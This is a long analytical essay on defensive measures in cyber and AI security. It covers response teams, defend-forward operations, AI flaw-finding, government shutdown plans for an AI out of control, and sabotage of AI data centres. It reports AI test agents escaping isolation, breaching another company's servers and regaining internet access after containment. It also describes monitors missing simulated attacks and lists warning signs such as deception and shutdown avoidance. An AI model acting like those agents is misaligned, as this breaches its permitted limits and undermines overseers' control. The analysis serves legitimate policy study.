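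The rule bars governments from attacking response teams and from using their own teams to attack others. It resembles the protection of army medics, whom soldiers may not shoot as long as the medics take no part in the fighting. The two halves depend on each other, because a government that used its team to hack a rival would give the rival a reason to attack the team. In Jervis's terms, the rule is meant to make defence distinguishable from attack. But unlike a shelter, which is recognisably defensive because it cannot move, a response team is recognisable as defensive only as long as its government keeps its promise not to use it for attacks.

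A second expert group repeated the rule in 2021, and the United Nations published guidance with it. Under that guidance, states could declare publicly that they will not use their teams for attacks, and adopt rules that separate the teams' work from other government functions. They should also avoid politicising the teams and respect their independence.

Nobody monitors compliance with the rule against attacking response teams, and the attacks that would break it are secret. In early 2024 hackers broke into two systems at CISA, the American agency responsible for national incident response. CISA took the systems offline but did not publicly name a culprit. The systems held information about infrastructure and chemical plants, so it is unclear whether the rule covers the intrusion. Governments rarely, if ever, accuse one another of breaking the rule, but that is weak evidence that they follow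 it.

Some governments place their incident response teams inside intelligence agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which handles major incidents, is part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, and Canada has a similar arrangement. This does not break the rule, and defenders gain from the intelligence agency's knowledge of foreign hackers. But a foreign government that sends the British centre its network logs is also giving them to an organisation that breaks into networks.

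Trust between the teams has suffered for other reasons too. Court records from 2016 showed that researchers at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses the original CERT had worked on unmasking users of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. The records also showed that the Pentagon had funded the work and that the FBI had obtained the results by subpoena. FIRST, the main international association of response teams, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022. China's response bodies have published reports accusing American intelligence agencies of hacking. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm K* describes a community founded on trust that has come under growing scrutiny and pressure.

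### A telephone book for crises

A team that traces an attack to another country needs somebody there to contact. In May 2024 the UN launched a global directory of diplomatic and technical contacts. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) traces the directory back to a proposal in the 2015 report. Ninety-two states had joined by the launch. The number reached 116 by February 2025 (Digital Watch, *Agenda item 5*, 2025) and passed 120 that autumn (Digital Watch, *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, 2025).

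The UN's disarmament office tests the directory by emailing the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. It sent the first test in June 2024 and helped run the first simulation exercise in March 2025. States still have not agreed on a standard form for messages, even a voluntary one.

In July 2026, governments discussed how the directory was working at the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Russia, which claims credit for proposing the directory, put membership at 125 states but complained that some contact details no longer worked and that technical contacts were not always available. It also said some governments, particularly those that accuse other states of cyberattacks, ignored its requests for political reasons. Russia wants the directory to be an alternative to such accusations, so it has an interest in presenting unanswered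 messages as bad faith.

Australia warned against using the directory to overwhelm other countries' contacts. Vanuatu pointed out that small states staff several overlapping networks with the same few officials. Argentina argued that besides passing connection tests, governments had to trust the directory enough to use it in an emergency. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) described the directory as a voluntary tool for cases where no other contact exists.

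Tonga said that established relationships brought it rapid help after an attack on its health system the previous year. It later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those it held responsible. This is encouraging for cooperation between friendly states, but the directory is most needed between rivals, and no public account yet shows that it has calmed a crisis between them.

The directory also contains no information about its members' offensive cyber capabilities. According to Dominioni, a few states proposed greater openness about cyber capabilities during the talks that created the directory, but the idea gained no further support. Governments were willing to exchange telephone numbers and national strategies, but not the information that would best help a rival judge whether they were preparing an attack.

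### Buchanan's dilemma

The rule on response teams assumes that defenders stay on their own networks. The political scientist Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) that serious defenders often have good reason to operate outside them.

He starts by arguing that a cyberattack can take a long time to prepare. A general can aim a missile at a new target quickly, but a hacker who wants to switch off a particular power station may need months inside its network to learn how it works. A government that might want this option in a war therefore has to break in during peacetime.

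Governments also have a defensive reason to break into a rival's networks. A government with access to a rival's hacking unit can learn which tools the unit is building and whom it plans to attack, and can prepare its own networks in time. But if the rival discovers the intrusion, it cannot tell whether the intruder wanted warning or was preparing an attack, because the same access could serve either purpose. Even an intruder that only wanted warning could later decide to attack. The rival therefore has reason to assume the worst and break into the intruder's networks in turn.

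Buchanan's best evidence that defensive intrusions happen comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. They describe how the US National Security Agency (NSA) broke into computers used by Chinese hackers it called Byzantine Candor, and used what it learned to protect American networks. According to *de Volkskrant*, Dutch intelligence also entered the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014, watched its members through a security camera, and warned Washington as they attacked the State Department.

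Such access does not guarantee a warning. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, yet American officials did not foresee how destructive the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures would be. The access was more useful afterwards, when it helped them identify the attacker.

Intrusions meant for attack and for defence are sometimes easier to tell apart than Buchanan suggests, because the choice of target can reveal the purpose. In February 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, had entered the networks of American energy, water and transport companies, and concluded that it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. A water company has few secrets worth stealing, and access to its network would give China no warning of an American attack. Access to a hacking unit's computers, by contrast, is clearly useful for defence.

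Many targets fall between these extremes. An intruder can use the same access to a telephone company or a military headquarters for warning, ordinary espionage or disruption. American investigators also had months to study Volt Typhoon, while a government that found unknown code in its command network during a crisis might have hours. In the *Texas National Security Review* in 2020, Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham concluded that the risk of such a discovery escalating a crisis between the United States and China could not be dismissed.

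### Defending forward

Two years after Buchanan's book, the Pentagon openly adopted the kind of defence he had worried about. In its 2018 cyber strategy, it promised to "defend forward" by disrupting malicious activity at its source, even when that activity fell short of armed conflict. The *Washington Post* later reported that during the congressional elections that November, US Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had spread propaganda during the 2016 election.

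Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett supplied much of the theory. They argue that rivals are in constant contact online, so waiting for an attack lets an opponent accumulate small gains that eventually matter a great deal. Deterrence works badly here because no single intrusion is worth a war. They expect each side to learn from regular contact which operations the other will tolerate, making the competition more stable.

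Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, argued in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2019 that the effect of American pressure depends on how opponents respond. If the pressure makes hacking harder, they may do less of it. If they see it as aggression, they may build larger forces and hack more, and each side will think the other started it. Healey wanted the Pentagon to decide in advance what evidence would show that its policy was failing.

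The argument remains unsettled. No American operation under the policy is known to have started a war, and states have usually answered cyber operations with sanctions, indictments or more hacking. But the intrusions the policy was meant to stop have continued. In 2020 Russian intelligence spent months inside American government networks after tampering with SolarWinds software, and a private security company found the intrusion. American operations have also gone beyond warning and disruption. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that Cyber Command had placed potentially crippling code inside Russia's power grid, though President Trump denied the report. Russian planners who believed it had grounds to treat any American intrusion as preparation for an attack.

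"Hunt forward" operations are easier to justify. Cyber Command sends a team to another country, at its government's invitation, to look for intruders on networks there. One team worked in Ukraine from December 2021 until shortly before the Russian invasion. General Timothy Haugh, who led the command, told Congress in 2024 that it had carried out 22 of these missions in 17 countries during the previous year. The teams often publish the malicious code they find, which helps other defenders and forces the hackers to replace their tools.

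A hunt forward team does much the same work as a national response team, and it does not enter rivals' networks. But its members are American soldiers from a command that also carries out cyberattacks, and they work on networks in countries near Russia or China. Moscow could reasonably suspect them of gathering other information while they are there. The host country could reduce that suspicion by supervising the team and publishing its findings, or by inviting civilians instead.

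### How officials react

Backups and software updates should alarm a rival least. They work only on their owner's networks, and a rival that never meant to attack loses nothing when they improve. These measures might embolden a government, as critics feared shelters would, because a country that can restore its power supply in hours has less to fear from retaliation against its grid. But its opponent could still retaliate with sanctions or missiles, so good backups do not remove the main reasons for restraint.

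A response team should cause a rival little more concern, as long as it works only in its own country and is separate from the intelligence services. Breaking into a rival's computers to get warning of attacks is the most threatening of the three measures, because the rival finds an intruder on its own systems and has to guess the purpose.

No published wargame seems to have tested this ranking by giving officials each measure and recording their reactions. The available games deal mostly with attacks. Jacquelyn Schneider reviewed games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. Players hesitated to launch cyberattacks before a war because they feared escalation, yet they rarely used force in response to cyberattacks on their own side. Players may therefore overestimate how strongly others will react to an intrusion, although a game cannot reproduce the fear of a real crisis.

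Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a larger game with 580 players, which they reported in *International Organization* in 2023. Each group advised a fictional country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether the players had a secret way to disable the rival's nuclear command system, and whether their own system had a similar weakness. Players who feared for their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons, though some wanted to delegate or automate the decision to launch. Players with the secret access posed the greater danger, because their confidence in it encouraged them to attack the rival's nuclear forces.

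The game's result supports Buchanan's concern about intrusions, but he emphasised fear in the government that discovers an intruder, while the game points to overconfidence in the government that has broken in. The players held a tool for attack, so the result applies to intrusions meant to give warning only if a government is tempted to use the same access to attack.

### When AI finds the flaws

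Backups remain purely protective, but AI has made the search for software flaws harder to classify as defensive or offensive. A program that finds a flaw helps a defender fix it and an attacker exploit it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, concluded that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

By late 2025, both attackers and defenders were using AI. In July Google said that its AI system Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that hackers already knew about and were about to exploit. Four months later Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The percentage is an estimate by Anthropic, which sells the model.

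Tests in 2026 suggest that AI was only briefly better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. Early that year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser but produced only two working attacks in several hundred attempts. In April, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had produced 181 working attacks in a similar test. The company limited access to the new model to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first, and said that more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

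Repair is therefore the bottleneck. A software company may fix a flaw in days, but a hospital might wait months to install the update because it cannot easily switch off its equipment. Publishing the update can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Defenders have some advantages, including access to private source code and the chance to test a program before selling it, but these are of little use to organisations running old software that nobody maintains.

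Restricting a powerful model to trusted defenders is sensible while so many software flaws remain unfixed, but countries without access may see the restriction as an attempt to keep an advantage. At the United Nations session in July 2026, Iran asked for a new confidence-building measure that would give every state access to security products and tools. American officials have reason to object, because a tool that finds flaws in Iranian hospital software would also find them in American hospital software.

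Governments could instead report the flaws they find. Buchanan suggested that this could be a costly signal, because a state can no longer use a flaw for attack once the manufacturer fixes it. The UN's 2021 rules already encourage responsible reporting, but Dominioni recounts that states did not agree to make it a separate confidence-building measure. The signal is also hard to interpret. The US government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it had kept. A rival cannot tell from the first number alone whether the US has given up most of its means of attack or only the least useful ones.

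## National plans for stopping an AI system out of control

Incident response teams mostly deal with intrusions directed by people. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents broke out of their test environment and into another company's servers without anyone telling them to. OpenAI stopped them once it tried, so the incident fell short of a full loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it.

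A government preparing for a worse case needs shutdown capacity, meaning the technical means, authority and practice to stop an AI system on demand. It also needs recovery capacity, the ability to restore services and limit harm afterwards. Most of this work should give rivals little reason to worry. But some of the proposed measures, including one that uses nuclear weapons, would extend into other countries.

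### From warning to recovery

If an AI system copied itself from its developer's data centre to rented computers in several countries, somebody would have to notice, and somebody with authority would have to decide that it was an emergency. Engineers could then stop the system on the hardware they knew about while investigators looked for copies elsewhere. Hospitals, banks and power companies would also have to restore whatever the system or the shutdown had disrupted.

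Governments depend heavily on developers to notice when an AI system is out of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven warning signs, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and taking resources without permission, and sets warning levels from 0 to 5.

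The July incident shows how hard such a scale is to apply. Level 1 covers warning signs seen only in research or controlled tests, while level 4 covers measurable harm, or three or more warning signs in one case. OpenAI's agents were in a controlled test and harmed a real company, so an official could have justified assigning it either level.

Officials also disagree about what counts as loss of control. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any AI system that deviates from rules set by its designers or operators, which would cover many ordinary faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A government that used the senators' definition to trigger its emergency plan would face constant alarms, while one that used the narrower definition might act too late. *Degrees,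 Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading incidents by how many people they harm, how badly, and how hard they are to stop. Somebody would still have to decide which grade calls for a shutdown, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for an emergency response in AI companies' published safety frameworks.

Gruetzemacher (2026) describes the later stages in more detail in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. Containment means depriving the system of something it needs, such as data centres, networks, electricity, factories or robots. For accidents in which many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, he recommends an automatic circuit breaker to stop them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. A system that resists control may adapt to each measure, so he recommends that officials authorise a planned series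 of increasingly strong ones.

Responders have to find and remove any surviving copies of a contained system before the restrictions end, because those copies can start again afterwards. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that when a system has spread abroad, this requires either cooperation between governments or a violation of other countries' sovereignty. The restrictions also do damage. A long power cut, for example, would endanger people who rely on medical equipment and could disrupt supplies of food and medicine.

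He sorts his measures by the severity of the incident, from isolating one system to shutting down power and industry. A rival government would care more about whose computers the measures affect, because it would find a mild measure applied to its own computers more alarming than a drastic one applied to someone else's.

### What OpenAI did, and what it changed

In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI said that AI agents it was testing had compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they targeted Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold solutions to their test.

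The company had several chances to act sooner. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software server. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

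Another alarm came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, and during those five and a half hours the agents gained more access to OpenAI's own systems. The company has conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

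OpenAI could detect the agents and had the means to stop them. Its main failures were misjudging what the alarms meant and not getting that information to people who could act on it. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the messages between agents were.

The new procedure is meant to correct this. OpenAI is defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around restrictions or unauthorised coordination between agents, and how to respond at each level of severity. It is also deciding who may pause a system, isolate it, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Engineers are building tools to halt every test of a given type across the company, and to end a test automatically if the staff on call do not answer.

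An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, responders must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is now the default, whereas in June the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

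The time limit alone might not have changed the decision of 27 June. The staff knew the alarm was real and what had caused it, but did not think it serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI's definitions of serious behaviour would have mattered more that day than its deadline.

Automatic monitoring also misses problems. Axios reports that in ten trials with 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitoring never caught half of the attacks and caught only eight every time. Once staff know about a problem, stopping the agent can be fairly simple if it depends on one company's accounts. MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells a product that can halt a single request, an agent or a customer's entire account, and block the credentials the agent needs.

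These measures give a rival no reason for alarm because they act on a company's own computers and accounts. A foreign government whose hospitals might be the next target should welcome them. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems, which makes sense on its own hardware because a false alarm would do little more than interrupt a test. An automatic rule for disconnecting a country's power stations would be much harder to justify.

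### What governments have prepared

China has added AI to its system for managing disasters. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that authorities should monitor and prevent. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that Chinese law divides any emergency into four phases, covering prevention, early warning, rescue and reconstruction. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, published guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines advise companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs, respond quickly to incidents and review their response afterwards.

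A company can follow this advice without having a way to stop an AI system that has escaped. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. They propose that developers commit in advance to taking specific precautions if tests show that a model has become dangerous. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Such commitments would make an emergency less likely but would add little to China's ability to respond to one.

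European and American rules mainly require developers to report incidents to the authorities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A California law in force since January 2026 requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours to report safety incidents.

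A report can help officials warn other possible victims, but a developer can only report what it has noticed. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, so even a one-hour reporting deadline would not have helped Hugging Face. Even when a report arrives in time, officials need the legal power to order a shutdown and people who know how to carry it out, which a reporting law does not provide.

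This is why Somani and colleagues recommend more than reporting. They want governments to track large computing resources, protect employees who raise concerns and coordinate with one another. They also want developers to prepare containment measures and practise their escalation procedures regularly. Stix and colleagues similarly call for emergency plans that are easy to put into effect. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises on loss of control and concluded that there was a serious gap in understanding of what it could involve.

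Gruetzemacher thinks governments can install circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. Stronger measures, such as dividing up the national network or cutting power to data centres, need national security authority. These measures are still domestic if a government applies them on its own territory, but a large data centre may serve customers in many countries, who would lose service without warning.

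### Vermeer's last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. He concentrates on three options that might work everywhere and that the US government could conceivably carry out quickly and alone. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre.

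The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long.

But the pulse is that strong only over a limited area. One explosion would produce more than three-quarters of the maximum strength over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering an area the size of the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would also weaken the field, tenfold if they are windowless and have metal siding, and Vermeer suspects that large data centres are among the better-protected buildings.

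Power lines are more vulnerable, so the attack might leave the AI running in shielded buildings with their own electricity while people lost the power and communications they needed to fight it. Vermeer considers the attack justifiable only if it would reduce the AI's ability to threaten humanity more than it reduced humanity's ability to respond, and nobody could be sure of that beforehand.

Other countries would also have to refrain from retaliating. Vermeer warns that without communication and believable signals of intent, the attack would "look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike". The explosions would have to be spaced out so the atmosphere could recover between pulses. Russian or Chinese leaders would see American warheads going off one after another while their own power grids failed, and would have to decide whether to launch their missiles before losing them. Even a government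 that believed the American explanation might retaliate for the damage.

Vermeer's second option is to shut down the global internet so that copies of the AI could not spread or coordinate. One method is to disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. The US government has some leverage over this directory because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But networks keep local copies of the directory, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Another method would require all the largest network operators to withdraw the routes that carry traffic, and most of these operators are probably based abroad.

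Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Cutting off the busiest ten or twenty exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet.

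Vermeer discusses foreign retaliation mainly in connection with nuclear weapons, but an internet shutdown could also look like an attack. Factories, banks, traffic systems and some military functions depend on the internet. A government that lost all of these at once because of an American decision would have good reason to suspect that a war was starting, and the shutdown would make it harder for American officials to explain what they had done.

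His third option is to use specialised AI against the escaped system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the computers running the system and use up the processing power it needs. A "hunter/killer" program would spread from computer to computer and delete the system. Both are more selective than a pulse or a shutdown, but they remain speculative. They might not work against a sophisticated AI, and they could themselves escape control.

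Such a program would also create an extreme version of Buchanan's dilemma. A foreign government that found American software spreading through its networks and deleting files could not easily tell whether the software was meant to find an AI or to prepare the way for disabling the country's armed forces. Digital vermin would behave much like the Morris worm of 1988, except that a government would have released them on purpose.

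Vermeer concludes that none of the existing options is likely to be reliable, and that countries need to coordinate and plan before a crisis. Above all, he stresses preventing such a crisis.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

American officials would have to decide whether to use measures like these while still unsure what had attacked them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that put players in this position. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 people each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the final run. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

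Each run lasted two hours. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the president's national security adviser. In the first round, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

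The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was an uncontrolled AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

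The United States could hardly ask China for help with computer networks while threatening it near Taiwan. Waiting for better evidence was also risky, because more attacks might follow. Players said that uncertainty about who was behind the attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action. If they wrongly blamed China, they would provoke the government whose help they needed most, while the AI continued to spread.

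The Hugging Face incident shows that such uncertainty can arise. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July but did not hear from OpenAI until 20 July that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. A four-day delay may be tolerable when the victim is a private company in peacetime. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company during a dispute over Taiwan, Beijing might have spent those days treating the intrusion as an American attack.

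Players identified some measures worth taking no matter who was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures protect the United States without requiring action against another country.

They doubted, however, that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They did not know which systems were most at risk, which infrastructure to unplug first or how to reach the companies that owned it. Many of the robots might be foreign-made, so the government would need their manufacturers' help. Some players wanted shutdown switches physically built into machines, because a compromised machine might not obey a command sent over a network. In two runs, players also raised concerns about security and civil rights, since a switch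 that can stop every robot in a country gives considerable power to whoever controls it.

The exercise is better evidence of American priorities than of how rivals would react. Everyone played an American official, so no one played a Chinese official deciding whether an American lockdown was a precaution or a preparation for war. RAND also designed the scenario to explore loss of control, so the exercise can't be used to estimate how likely such a crisis is or how often officials would misjudge it.

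### Preparation as reassurance or threat

Leaders who have no moderate way to stop a dangerous AI may use a reckless one, or do nothing until it is too late. A plan for isolating data centres gives them something useful to do while investigators work out who is to blame. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) turns this idea into a general strategy for the arrival of AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prioritise avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, rather than trying to win the race. A country that can absorb a shock has less need to react to the first sign of one, as Jervis argued about states with strong defences.

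Gruetzemacher also expects backup systems to make leaders more willing to authorise an emergency shutdown, if they know that the harm will be manageable. He adds that backups would make an AI system planning to seize control less sure of success, a form of deterrence by denial. This second benefit is speculative, since it requires the AI to weigh its chances and hold back when they look poor. The effect on leaders is more plausible, but it also makes a drastic shutdown after a false alarm more likely.

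A rival could find the same preparations threatening. A country whose hospitals, factories and armed forces can work without the internet has less to lose from shutting it down for everyone. Critics of city shelters raised the same objection. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy also includes developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military forces, so a rival might not see it as purely protective.

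Backup power and paper records are poor evidence of a plan to attack, because every country has reason to want them, if only to cope with storms and ordinary hackers. They become more worrying if the same government is developing software that spreads through foreign networks, just as shelters were more worrying when the country building them also had accurate missiles. The objection that defensive preparations are disguised weapons is therefore weak when applied to domestic measures but strong when applied to Vermeer's three options.

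Those options are also the least likely to work, so a government that promised not to use them without other countries' consent would give up little protection. Rivals might not believe the promise, since they could not easily verify that no secret program exists, and the United States will keep its nuclear weapons whatever it says about AI. But the government could at least avoid building and rehearsing such attacks as part of its emergency plans.

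Searching for copies abroad is harder to give up, because a system that survives in one country can spread again to the rest. The least threatening way to search is for each government to examine computers on its own territory when another sends a warning with technical evidence. To do this in time, governments would have to agree beforehand on whom to call and what evidence to share, possibly through the channel for AI incidents that Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026. They would also have to be willing to admit quickly when an escaped system was their own.

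## Protecting AI data centres against sabotage

Vermeer asked what a government could do to foreign computers once an AI system had escaped. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to sabotage a rival's AI system earlier, while it is still being built. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It works only while data centres are easy to damage, so hardening them against sabotage, hacking or physical attack could make the race more dangerous.

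### Stopping a rival before it wins

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state with sole control of it might quickly develop weapons that no rival could resist, possibly including a missile shield that could stop nuclear retaliation. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Either prospect would give rivals reason to stop the project, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage it rather than wait. A government that foresaw this would not seek dominance.

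Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already argued that a state racing to build superintelligence risks attack by its rivals. It could avoid attack only if those rivals did not understand the stakes, could not see the project or still expected to win. They concluded that states should agree not to race. Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections, but they think the threat of sabotage can restrain states before any treaty exists.

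The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff that depended on assured retaliation. Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage under MAIM would come before the rival had attacked anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares such sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

The possible measures form an escalation ladder. Espionage comes first, followed by covert sabotage, such as stealing a model or spoiling its training. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks on them, and finally wider hostilities that could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to explain the ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a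 war.

They also recommend building large data centres far from cities. This would save lives in an attack, but it would also make an attack easier to order. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the rideout strategy, notes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a state trying to deter attacks might instead place likely targets near civilians, so that a strike would seem more likely to escalate.

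Some American analysts are already considering attacks on AI data centres. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, has written that the United States should prepare for China to develop human-level AI first. The options he discusses include cyberattacks and, as the most dangerous last resort, bombing.

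### Is a data centre more like a city or a missile silo?

If one government protected its AI project so well that nobody could sabotage it, its rival would lose the means to stop a bid for dominance. The rival would therefore have reason to attack before the protection was complete, as Lewis Strauss feared the Soviet Union might do if Americans began building shelters. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences to keep both superpowers vulnerable, and propose formal understandings not to fortify data centres. They think fortification is impractical, but warn that even rumours of it could frighten a rival.

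The treaty is a good precedent only if protecting a data centre is like protecting a city. Cold War strategists worried about city defences but mostly welcomed better protection for missiles. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, applies the reasoning about missiles to AI. He argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the nuclear standoff, which was stable because neither side could launch a successful first strike. He wants the United States to conceal, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody expects to gain by attacking it, and he would combine this with American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want a more resilient AI industry to deter war.

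But unlike a missile in its silo, which can only retaliate, a data centre might produce something that permanently ends its owner's vulnerability. Whether protecting data centres is like protecting silos therefore depends on how fast AI changes the balance of power. If AI's advantages arrive gradually, protection removes a temptation to attack and does the rival little harm. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, the same protection takes away the rival's last chance to avoid defeat.

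### Could anyone bury one?

Buildings above ground cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, so a government determined to protect its AI project might put it deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre, adding several years. The total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. Cooling the machines would be much harder than in today's smaller underground facilities, and expanding the site tenfold would be close to impossible. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

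Data centres in use in 2026 support this argument. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports estimates that Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws 751 megawatts, and that the OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts. Both have known addresses. Nearly all that electricity turns into heat, so a buried copy of the Indiana site would have to move some 750 megawatts of heat to the surface. Its cooling equipment and power lines would remain exposed there as obvious targets for sabotage. CircleID's *The Kinetic Frontier*, an opinion article, describes a trend towards putting AI sites underground but names no project.

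On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security. Services failed across the region. Iran later threatened a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it. The attacks showed that cheap drones can reach expensive buildings, but they are weak evidence for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence, and neither Gulf state has nuclear weapons. China would run a far greater risk by attacking a data centre in Indiana, because the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

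The attacks also gave data centre owners an ordinary reason to add protection. Stronger roofs and anti-drone defences would do little against a hypersonic missile, so a company in the Gulf could install them without greatly reducing China's ability to stop an American project.

### Would the threat work?

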